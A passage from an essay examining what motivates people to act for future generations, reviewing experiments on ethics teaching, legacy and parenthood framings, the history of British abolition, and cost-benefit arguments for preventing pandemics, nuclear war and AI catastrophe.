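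Professional ethicists spend decades with moral arguments, and Schwitzgebel mentions a survey of how much they give to charity. Among professors who gave anything in 2008, ethicists reported giving an average of 3.7% of their income, other philosophers 2.6% and professors in other fields 3.6%. Ethicists may have been a little less likely to give nothing. If years of moral argument made people much more generous, ethicists should have given a far larger share of their income than professors in other fields.

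### What students ate for lunch

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) provides the best evidence that teaching can change real behaviour. The researchers divided 1,332 philosophy students in California into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and were offered an optional video. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students.

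Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among those who had discussed charity. Opinions also shifted, with 43% of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Singer and Cokelet had expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, thinking of the ethics professors, had predicted no detectable change, which makes the result more persuasive.

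This is better evidence than any promised share of a prize, because students were spending their own money on food for weeks afterwards and probably not thinking about researchers. But argument was only part of the class, since the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians and the video showed factory farms. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that the example of classmates and teachers had mattered most and the reasoning least, while Singer and Cokelet gave reason a larger role.

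Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then tried to separate these influences in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). The teaching assistants had a variety of diets, and only half the classes saw a film. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases, while it stayed constant among students who had taken none of the courses. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions or to how many pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, though it may have had some effect on what they bought. Reading and discussion therefore probably have some effect without a film. However, the purchase figures come from only 113 students, too few to measure the film's contribution well.

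The pandemic stopped the researchers from following these students for longer. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante ran a similar study in economics classes for a whole academic year. Students heard about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it, and meat fell from about 58% of their purchases to about 54%. By the end of the year, that share had gradually returned to roughly its starting level. One class didn't produce a lasting habit, even though students could act on the lesson just by choosing another dish.

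### The abolition of the slave trade

Experiments test the effects of minutes or hours of argument, but a social movement can argue for fifty years. The campaign against slavery is the strongest case that such prolonged argument can work.

In the 1780s Britain was the leading slave-trading nation. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787 to end the trade. Five years later Parliament received 519 petitions against it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an Act to end slavery in most of the empire. The navy hunted slave ships until the 1860s. Few of the people who paid for this effort had anything to gain from it. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years and led to about 5,000 British deaths.

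In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses the history of abolition to argue that a small group of thoughtful people can change a society's values for a very long time. He starts with Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who shamed slave-owning members of his church in Pennsylvania until many of them turned against him. MacAskill relies on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that British abolitionism could easily never have happened. If that is right, economic progress did not make the end of slavery inevitable, and the campaigners made a difference.

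The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline and its manufacturers wanted free trade. On this view, the moral campaign succeeded because agreeing with it was no longer expensive. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade and the colonies were still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Few historians now accept Williams's account of the ban in its original form, though the economic argument has more force for the abolition of slavery in the 1830s, when the sugar planters were weaker.

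Political explanations are more of a problem for MacAskill, and the best of them is Brown's own. People had called slavery wrong for generations without organising against it, another case of the motivation problem. Brown largely credits the American Revolution with turning this opinion into a movement. During the dispute, British and colonial writers accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and slavery was the obvious evidence. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that its empire still deserved respect. Evangelicals such as William Wilberforce also hoped that the cause would restore the standing of religion in public life. Brown calls the credit that abolitionists could earn "moral capital". In Birnbacher's terms, non-moral motives such as the wish for recognition reinforced a duty that many people had already accepted.

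Kaufmann and Pape add that abolitionist members of Parliament sometimes held the balance between the parties and could trade their votes for action. They also think that religious abolitionists wanted above all to cleanse their own society of sin, and cared less about Africans than their speeches suggest.

The abolitionists did not rely on moral argument alone either. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence that the trade killed British sailors at a high rate. In 1806 the campaigners got Parliament to ban the supply of slaves to foreign colonies, largely by presenting the ban as a wartime blow against France. Enslaved people themselves made slavery harder to maintain by rebelling, in Haiti from 1791 and in Jamaica in 1831. The Act of 1833 set aside £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending at the time, to compensate the owners.

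Moral argument seems to have been necessary for abolition, but not sufficient. Without it, ambitious people would have had no cause to gain credit from, and petitioners would have had nothing to ask for. It took effect when politics, faith and national pride happened to support the same goal.

The analogy with abolition is also weak for emissions. Most people who signed petitions against slavery owned no slaves, so for them abolition meant slightly more expensive sugar and some tax. Nearly everyone who might sign a petition about sea level in 2300 burns fuel, so cutting emissions would require them to change their own behaviour.

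### Victims nobody can see

Piotr Wygnanski, a Catholic priest who researches the motivation to protect humanity's future, argued in 2025 that longtermists put too much faith in argument. He accepts the principle and thinks a moderate duty to future people is hardly controversial, but he believes that refining the case for it now brings diminishing returns.

One reason he gives is that people differ in how strongly they respond to a duty they have reasoned their way to. Some act on the conclusion of an argument, but most need stronger feelings before they will put strangers ahead of themselves and their families. A friend of his in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, made a similar point, saying that well-educated people who love graphs find it easy to persuade others like themselves but may not persuade anyone else.

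The experiments support part of this. People in the third lecture experiment already averaged 66 out of 100 without hearing any argument for longtermism, so agreement had limited room to rise, and the increase from the lecture didn't show up in their effort. But participants in these studies were ordinary internet users in six countries rather than philosophy enthusiasts, and their answers did move. The averages don't show whether everyone moved slightly or a few people moved a lot.

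The best reply to Wygnanski is that a movement may need to persuade only a few people. The abolition committee of 1787 had twelve members. If a lecture turned one listener in a thousand into a Clarkson, an experiment of this size would not detect it, yet it might matter more than an average effect of d = 0.2 across everybody. This reply concedes a lot, because the few would still have to move everyone else by some means other than the argument that moved them. Publicizing the argument may also achieve more than refining it, since a more careful paper on decision theory will persuade almost nobody new, while plenty of people have never heard even the simple version.

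Wygnanski also argues that longtermists are wrong to treat concern for the future as the next step in a widening of moral concern that has already taken in slaves and animals. In those earlier cases, he says, campaigners could point to the injury. People could see slavery, and activists can film a slaughterhouse, but nobody can film a flood in 2300. He rejects the comparison with wartime sacrifice for the same reason, since people gave up luxuries in response to a war that was already happening.

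Most Britons never saw a plantation either, so abolitionists had to make slavery visible. They used a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of people packed below deck, and the autobiography that Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published in 1789. But some students changed their lunches without seeing the film, which suggests that argument can also work without pictures. In the experiment by Lindauer and colleagues, the photograph had no clear advantage over argument.

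Still, Wygnanski has found a real difference. The *Brookes* was an actual ship, and Equiano could answer people who doubted him. A picture of a drowned street in 2300 is a forecast, and anyone who dislikes the policy it supports can call it an invention. Enslaved people could also rebel, which people not yet born can't do.

Imagining the victims makes up for some of this. Spending thirty seconds picturing Mary's suffering 200 years from now raised people's empathy for her. In the climate paper by Syropoulos and colleagues, the broken-glass task, which involves an injured child, was the only one of four that increased giving, by about 45 cents after a single exercise of a few minutes. Abolitionists repeated their images for decades, and no experiment has tried anything similar for the distant future.

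## Can love of descendants, legacy or belonging do what duty does not?

In experiments lasting a few minutes, appeals to descendants, legacy or belonging move people about as much as moral argument does. These motives may still achieve more over a lifetime, because being a parent lasts much longer than a lecture. But people feel much less love for descendants who will be alive in 2300 than for nearer ones, and loyalty to a group can harm people outside it.

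Birnbacher puts more hope in such indirect motives than in duty alone. A mother who saves for her daughter acts from love for someone she knows. She need not feel anything for people in 2300, whom she can't picture, but they may benefit if each generation does the same for its children.

### The chain of love

The Australian philosopher John Passmore described a "chain of love" in which each generation looks after only its children and grandchildren, yet concern passes from one generation to the next. Parents also know far better what their children will need than what people will need three generations later.

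Birnbacher works the idea out in numbers. A generation's total welfare includes its pleasure in how its descendants fare:

total = own welfare + 0.5 × children's total + 0.25 × grandchildren's total

He imagines six generations, with an energy shortage from generation 4 onwards. Generation 1 could prevent it by investing heavily in nuclear fusion, but this would halve its welfare, and it has no direct concern for generation 4, its great-grandchildren.

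| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare without the investment | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total without the investment | 5.94 | 5.69 | 4.38 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Own welfare with the investment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total with the investment | 7.75 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The totals have to be worked out backward from the last generation. Without the investment, generation 6 has a total of 1, because it has no descendants in the example. Generation 5 has 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and generation 4 has 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2. Generation 1 has a total of 5.94.

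Investing raises generation 1's total to 7.75, although its own welfare falls from 2 to 1. It gains because it cares about its children's total, which includes their concern for those who come after them. If it cared only about its own welfare and that of its children and grandchildren, its total would be 2 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 4.25 without the investment and 3.25 with it, so it would let the shortage happen.

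The concern does fade. Generation 1 gives its grandchildren's own welfare a weight of 0.5, made up of 0.25 directly and 0.5 × 0.5 through its children. Its great-grandchildren get 0.375, the next two generations get 0.31 and 0.25, and each later generation gets about 19% less than the one before. The eleventh generation after ours, which includes people born around 2300, has a weight of about 0.07. The fortieth, roughly a thousand years away, has a weight of about 0.00015, so generation 1 would give up one unit of welfare for it only if that generation gained more than 6,600 units.

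Birnbacher chose the two factors for illustration, and how fast concern fades depends on them. If people gave their children's and grandchildren's totals a weight of 0.5 each, the weight on later generations would settle at about two-thirds instead of fading away. Concern fades away whenever the two factors add up to less than 1.

Birnbacher himself calls the model "hopelessly unrealistic" in that it treats a whole generation as a single person. Wealthy parents mostly leave money to children who would be comfortable anyway, and parents of modest means have little to leave. The regions most likely to be hurt by future shortages are also the least able to pay to prevent them.

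### What parents do

If the chain works, reminding people of their descendants should make them more willing to pay for the future. Agneman, Henriks and colleagues tested this on 1,615 Swedish adults in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024). About half of them first said how many children they had or planned, then read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years. Agneman explains in Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) that the estimate reminds people that otherwise anonymous future generations will include their own descendants. These participants also divided an imaginary sum among people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500.

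All participants rated four policies that would make flying, food, fuel or clothing more expensive, and saw what each would cost them. The control group rated the policies before doing the exercise. The exercise raised average support by about 0.4 points on a 10-point scale (d = 0.15), and it did so whether the personal cost was low, medium or high.

The researchers can't tell whether the descendants or the act of dividing the sum made the difference. Dividing a sum among strangers in different centuries is closer to a lesson in fairness than to an appeal to family love. Support rose among women and the few non-binary participants but not detectably among men. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

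Having a child is a much bigger reminder. *Valuing the Future* (2024) uses a survey of the same 9,500 American adults in 2010, 2012 and 2014, 187 of whom became parents during that time. The share who thought climate change required immediate action rose by 4.3 percentage points more among new parents than among similar people who had no child, a difference of about eight of the 187. The new parents' opinions had not been moving in that direction before the birth. People who were already parents showed no such rise, so a message aimed at parents in general is unlikely to explain the change. The difference was still there up to two years later.

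However, the question mentioned no cost, and eight people are not many. Earlier studies comparing parents with non-parents gave mixed results, and some found no difference. Two survey experiments reported in *Valuing the Future* support the link. In one, writing a journal entry about their children made American parents give more weight to the future and raised their support for climate policy.

In *Climate Action for (My) Children*, Fornwagner and Hauser (2021) recruited 368 parents in Innsbruck, each out with a child aged 7 to 14, and gave every parent €69 to keep or to spend on planting trees nearby at €1.50 per tree. Some parents decided alone, and others in front of an adult stranger, a child they didn't know, or their own child.

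Parents whose own child was watching bought 39.6 trees on average, and those who decided alone bought 37.1. The difference (d ≈ 0.17) could be due to chance, and it was only marginally significant after the researchers adjusted for education, employment and other traits. Two-thirds of the parents spent the whole €69 on trees, which left little room for an increase. Even a large effect would have been hard to interpret, because parents may want to look generous in front of their children whether or not they are thinking of the children's future.

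### Leaving something behind

Not everyone has children, and people also want to leave other things behind. The philosopher Ernest Partridge calls the underlying motive self-transcendence, the wish to contribute to something that reaches beyond one's own life. Birnbacher expects it to become more important in rich countries, where religion has declined and further wealth no longer satisfies people. He thinks acting for the future suits this wish particularly well. A man who plants an oak wood can see himself as a link between the people who planted the woods he walks in and those who will walk in his.

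The person who plants a wood will never find out whether somebody felled it in 2150. Birnbacher observes that experience can't disappoint people who act on a motive like this, which makes the motive as durable as religious faith and as easy to abuse. He gives the example of Marxists, whose motivation wasn't weakened by the risk that their vision of the future was an illusion.

What people leave seems to depend on what they received. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologist Kimberly Wade-Benzoni had participants divide a resource between themselves and later participants, who stood in for later generations. Those who thought the previous owner had been generous to them were more generous to the next. Birnbacher also cites evidence that parents tend to help their children in the same way that their own parents helped them, by paying for education or leaving an inheritance. This pattern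 can keep a chain of love going, but a generation that feels its parents left it only debts may see no reason to do better.

In *How will I be remembered?* (2015), Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber found that writing about what they wanted future generations to remember them for made people intend to do more for the environment and promise more of a possible $10 prize to Trees for the Future. Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action* (2020) with 988 Americans aged 18 to 87, using a control group that explained how to scramble eggs. The legacy essay raised intentions by about 0.41 standard deviations, but gifts by only about 0.17, or some 54 cents.

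Even that may overstate the essay's effect, because participants also had to describe how they would have a positive impact on the environment or on other people after they died, which comes close to telling them what the researchers hoped to see. The researchers had expected the essay to work best on older people, since many psychologists think concern for the next generation grows with age. Older participants did have stronger intentions, but the essay affected every age group about equally.

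People who want to leave a legacy may want to be remembered or to make a difference. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, measured the two wishes separately in 505 Chinese adults, who could donate some of their 10-yuan participation fee to help future generations. The amount donated correlated more strongly with the wish to make a difference (0.28) than with the wish to be remembered (0.17). These are survey correlations, but they fit Birnbacher's doubt that posthumous fame motivates many people outside an elite. Zha and colleagues add that the wish for a legacy promotes choices that help future generations only in people who believe they can change the outcome, so it would not lead someone to install a heat pump if they doubted that this would affect the sea in 2300.

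### Communities and things worth keeping

The political philosopher Avner de-Shalit argues that people who are firmly part of a community care about its future because they care about the community. As Birnbacher puts it, somebody who thinks of herself as a German, a Christian or a scientist can hardly be indifferent to the future of Germany, Christianity or science.

Norman Care objects that nobody can exchange ideas about a common purpose with the unborn. De-Shalit's account answers this, because the members of his communities are linked across generations by moral similarity, which doesn't require conversation.

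But the resemblance is likely to fade. Birnbacher warns that the more generations separate us from our descendants, the less sure we can be that they will belong to the same moral community. The year 2300 is as far from us as 1752, when Britain was a leading slave-trading nation. A modern Briton may feel some kinship with the Britons of that time, but probably not because of shared values.

Hendrik Visser 't Hooft developed another of Passmore's ideas, that people protect things they value for their own sake. A person who loves Bach wants the music never to be lost, and so wants later generations to go on valuing it. The same is true of wild landscapes, scientific knowledge and democratic government. Someone can have this motive without knowing or loving future people. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold had a similar aim for his "land ethic". He thought that reasons about the distant future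 moved people too little, so he wanted them to love and respect the land itself.

There is some evidence for this motive. Birnbacher cites a 1999 study by Kals and colleagues in which people who were more emotionally attached to nature were more willing to protect it. Wickersham and colleagues also asked some participants to write about a place that mattered to them and imagine how climate change might alter it. This raised intentions (d ≈ 0.28) and increased gifts by about 63 cents (d ≈ 0.21), about as much as the legacy essay did.

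People who value a thing will protect it, but they won't necessarily protect the people who live near it. Someone who loves Bach has a reason to store the manuscripts above the flood line, but doing so does nothing for a family living by the harbour. Birnbacher also questions whether people in the distant future will have much use for our libraries of classical literature, or will miss the species we rescue. If they don't, some of the effort would have been better spent on problems we have now.

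### A world without successors

Samuel Scheffler thinks we already care a great deal about later generations without noticing it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the people who live on after us, he discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. In the novel, humanity has become infertile, and although this shortens nobody's life, people lose interest in much of what they used to do. Scheffler expects that we would react the same way. Yet we don't see the eventual death of everyone now alive as a catastrophe. He concludes that the arrival of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival.

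Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the characters in the novel will die and will also have no successors. Hiller compares them to a traveller who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples would be a nuisance, and losing the oranges as well would be fatal. This doesn't make the oranges more valuable, since losing the fruits in the opposite order would have the same effect. In the same way, we may accept our own deaths calmly only because others will follow us, and people who could live on indefinitely might be just as calm about having no successors.

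A fair comparison would offer people a choice between an ordinary lifespan with later generations and an indefinitely long life without them. Hiller suspects that many would choose the long life, but regards this as a question for social scientists. The novel is also weak evidence because its society breaks down partly for selfish reasons, as people hoard goods for an old age with nobody younger to look after them.

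Hiller's objection defeats the claim that we care more about later generations than about ourselves, but not the weaker claim that most people would be badly shaken to learn that humanity was about to end. Hiller replies that even this reaction may not come from deep concern for others, since we might lose it if we could live indefinitely. That hardly matters for the motivation problem, because nobody can live indefinitely. A more serious limit is that Scheffler's argument gives us a reason to prevent extinction but not to limit sea-level rise.

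### Letters to the future

Psychologists have also tried to make the future vivid without relying on any theory of why it matters. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 short exercises about climate change on the same measures, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. In one exercise, participants wrote a letter for a child they were close to to read in the future, describing what they were doing now about climate change.

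The letter raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other exercise, and it worked on nearly everyone except the most sceptical. Participants could also plant up to eight real trees by searching pages of numbers, but none of the 11 exercises increased the number of trees planted, and the letter seems to have reduced it.

One likely reason is that the longer exercises left people with less patience for the number search. When the researchers allowed for time spent, five of the exercises seemed to increase tree planting, but not the letter. About half of all participants had also already planted all eight trees, which limited the room for improvement. Neither academics nor members of the public accurately predicted the effects on tree planting when asked to forecast the American results.

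One of the five was a message appealing to what psychologists call binding moral foundations, such as loyalty to one's group, which makes it a rough test of belonging. It increased tree planting by 35% in the Gambia and cut it by 24% among wealthy Japanese. The 527 Gambians were spread over 12 groups, so only about 44 of them saw the message, and differences of this size between such small groups could easily be chance.

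Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, ran a second tournament with 7,624 Americans who accepted that the climate is changing. They compared 17 exercises by asking people how their intentions to do things such as drive less, eat vegan meals and donate had changed. The six exercises that raised these intentions all involved thinking about the future. The most effective was imagining oneself in a bad future that climate action could have prevented, followed closely by writing a letter to a child who would read it in 2050. Imagining a good future did not raise intentions.

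In another exercise, participants chose which of six moral values mattered most to them and read a message connecting it with climate change. The exercise did not raise their intentions to act, but it did make them think climate action would achieve more. Because participants could choose any of the six values, the exercise tested tailored moral messages rather than appeals to future generations.

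Sinclair and colleagues expected the exercises to work by making climate change feel closer, but the most successful ones worked on people's emotions without changing how distant it felt. The letter made people angrier, more hopeful and more determined. The researchers measured intentions and not behaviour, a serious gap because the letter in the 63-country tournament also changed what people said without making them work harder. A child who will read a letter in 2050 is already alive today, so neither letter tests concern for people in 2300.

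### Compared with moral argument

The table sets these exercises beside moral argument.

| Exercise | Source | Opinions or intentions | Money or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on longtermism | Syropoulos and colleagues | d = 0.21 to 0.43 | Gifts d = 0.19, effort unchanged |
| Descendants and dividing a sum | Agneman and colleagues | d = 0.15 | Not measured |
| Own child watching | Fornwagner and Hauser | Not measured | Trees bought d = 0.17, within the range of chance |
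| Legacy essay | Wickersham and colleagues | d = 0.41 | Gifts d = 0.17 |
| Essay about a loved place | Wickersham and colleagues | d = 0.28 | Gifts d = 0.21 |
| Letter to a child | Vlasceanu and colleagues | 2.6 points out of 100 | Effort seems to have fallen |

The results for opinions and intentions are hard to compare, because it is easier to agree that future people matter than to support a tax on one's own petrol. Gifts are easier to compare, because three of the exercises used nearly the same measure, a promise to give away part of a possible $10. On that measure, the lecture did as well as the essays. None of the exercises in the table made people put in more effort.

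In short experiments, these motives are no stronger than duty. Their advantage may be that ordinary life keeps renewing them. New parents still held their changed views up to two years after the birth, whereas researchers measured the effects of the lecture on longtermism only within minutes, so nobody knows how long those last. Birnbacher also sees these motives as support for moral ones, so appealing to both might work best. The evidence so far is discouraging, since combining Peter Singer's argument with a photograph of a child worked no better than using either alone.

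### Looking after one's own

A parent can protect a child without protecting anybody else. Suppose Ruth has $10,000 to spend on the heat pump or leave to her daughter. The benefit of lower emissions would be spread over billions of people, so her daughter would get a tiny share of it, but she would get the whole inheritance and could put it towards a house on higher ground. If Ruth acts only from love of her daughter, she should keep the gas boiler. Love of descendants helps the people of 2300 when it leads parents to support a policy that binds everyone, as the new parents in the American survey did, but it can just as easily lead wealthy families to pay only for their own protection.

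Loyalty to a group can do more harm. Birnbacher points out that movements with long-term aims, such as imperialism, colonialism and world revolution, are good at getting their members to put the cause before their own plans. A nation devoted to its own future could build sea walls and keep burning coal. Even feeling that nature is "ours" can do harm. Zha and colleagues found that Chinese participants who felt this more strongly donated more, but they also cite research in which a sense of ownership made people territorial, or more willing to exploit nature than to protect it.

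People favour their own group less when everyone concerned lives far in the future. This may make them less inclined to shut out the foreigners of 2300, but they probably also feel less loyalty to their compatriots of that time, and that loyalty was supposed to motivate them where duty could not.

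## Is it enough to point to dangers facing people alive today?

The danger to people alive today is reason enough to spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. In surveys, people also like this appeal better than longtermism. But it gives no reason to prevent harms that will begin after everyone alive today has died.

### A shorter argument

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that people who want to prevent human extinction too often begin with philosophy. They ask strangers to accept that someone in the year 30,000 matters as much as someone alive today, although many of them believe that AI or an engineered virus could kill those strangers within decades. Alexander would rather say that "you and everyone you know might die". Listeners can believe this without accepting a disputed moral theory,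 and if they object, it will probably be to the claim that the danger is real, which matters most. In Birnbacher's terms, this replaces a moral motive with a non-moral one, the wish to survive.

Two months earlier the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), had argued that it is enough to claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that a pandemic has at least a 0.1% chance. Each further claim is another point at which a listener may give up. Nanda cares much more about people alive now than about the distant future, yet he works full-time on preventing extinction. He admits that accepting the argument may not be enough to motivate someone, and that he relies partly on intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who admire the work.

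Alexander also thinks longtermists and thoughtful people who count only the living would rarely disagree about what to do. He invents an exception in which you could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would try to prevent the war, because extinction would also mean nobody is born afterwards. Alexander doubts such a choice ever comes up.

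Eli Lifland replied in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) that donors do face choices of this kind. He assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. That comes to

$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01) = $375 for each present life saved

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that global health work saves a life for about $4,500, so on these figures work on AI saves lives more cheaply. But Lifland thinks such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. For pandemics he used $1,000 a life, while the cautious estimate he started from implies about $104,000. Someone who counts only people alive today could therefore reasonably fund malaria nets instead. Alexander answered that ordinary people don't choose causes by calculating this way. Lifland thought it somewhat dishonest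 to recruit people with an argument that may depend on an unstated premise.

In a comment on Alexander's post, William MacAskill objected that campaigners should promote their goals rather than the current means of reaching them. People who eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does nothing for animals. Similarly, people who join a campaign because they fear for their lives may leave when the danger seems to recede. Some may even want to speed up AI if they think it will probably cure their diseases and the risk looks small by comparison. Nanda replied that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to be convinced of the risk anyway, so persuading them of longtermism first makes the task harder. Nanda is probably right about recruiting people to deal with one urgent danger. MacAskill's objection is stronger for policies such as emissions cuts, which have to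 continue for decades whether or not voters feel threatened.

### Which message people prefer

The research group Rethink Priorities tested some of these ideas in three pilot surveys for *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one, about 2,100 Americans rated names, descriptions or both. Longtermism did worst in all three conditions, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and catastrophic risk reduction highest and longtermism lowest. The researchers estimate that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the second least popular idea, over longtermism.

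The descriptions differed in concreteness as well as timescale. The one for catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while the one for longtermism mentioned only a positive influence on a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". People may have preferred the concrete wording. MacAskill cites earlier tests by the same group in which a message about the children of our children's children was among the three most successful. Such results are hard to guess, and bettors on the forecasting site Manifold predicted only two of six correctly.

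Extinction may not be the best present danger to mention, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to relate to a disaster that has never happened. Campaigners face the same difficulties when they talk about the year 2300.

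People who choose to hear about extinction can be persuaded that it is likely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk based on a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group.

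Few studies measure donations. In Coleman and DeSteno's donation experiment, describing victims alive today instead of 200 years from now raised the average gift by only 61 cents. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 American parents received either a factual climate report or a letter written by AI in the voice of a future person or child. The letters increased empathy but had no detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy. Parents who received the letters also thought a good future was less likely, which may have offset some of the benefit of the added empathy.

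### What cost-benefit analysis supports

A government can justify a policy by showing that it is worth the money, even if its citizens don't like the message. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that the American government could justify policies to prevent catastrophes with the cost-benefit analysis it already uses for road safety.

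They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of such a disaster over the next century is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

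Governments put a price on safety by estimating what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent an average of one death. The US Department of Transportation uses a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million and a main figure of $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure to value a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, nuclear arms control and AI safety research.

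| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today if the benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans already alive (80%) | $517 billion |
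| Cost of the package | less than $400 billion |

The package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also used their main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

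Most of this rests on the guess that the package would cut the risk by at least 0.1 points. If the cut were less than about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans would no longer cover the cost. Cutting 0.1 points from a risk of 1.85% means removing about one-eighteenth of it, which sounds feasible. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it means removing more than half. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer, because it doesn't depend on any unprecedented event. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad come about once a century. Reducing that 1% annual risk by a fifth would be worth

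0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

which is more than those measures would cost.

The whole package costs about $1,200 per person, or $10 a month for ten years. In the AP-NORC poll, only 30% of Americans supported a carbon fee of that size. People who pay for airbags may still vote against a good bargain if they doubt it will work.

Shulman and Thornley point out that although a safer world is in many people's interest, few have a self-interested reason to campaign for one, because a campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. They expect longtermists to do this work. So even a policy that would save enough people alive today to justify its cost may need some people with a moral motive to put it on the agenda.

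### What present people would not pay for

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to go much further than this. A policy that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify very high taxes and deep cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They also think it would achieve little more, because safety measures overlap. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped germ destroys civilisation, the overall risk is 1%. Halving the first chance cuts that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the second cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

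Shulman and Thornley do leave one task to longtermism, which is persuading people to pay for what they call pure longtermist goods. These do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Suppose refuges for 10,000 people cost $1.65 billion a year, or $16.5 billion a decade. With a 1.85% chance of catastrophe, they would save at most 185 present lives on average, at $89 million each, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of posterity, that would cover the whole cost, and Shulman and Thornley think the government should then count that willingness to pay as a benefit.

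To show that people could be persuaded, they cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% among those prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The study measured people's judgements and did not test whether they would pay for a refuge.

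Someone who counts only people alive today gives no extra weight to the deaths of the last survivors. If a pandemic kills 81% of 8 billion people instead of 80%, another 80 million die. If it kills 100% instead of 99%, another 80 million die too, but human history also ends.

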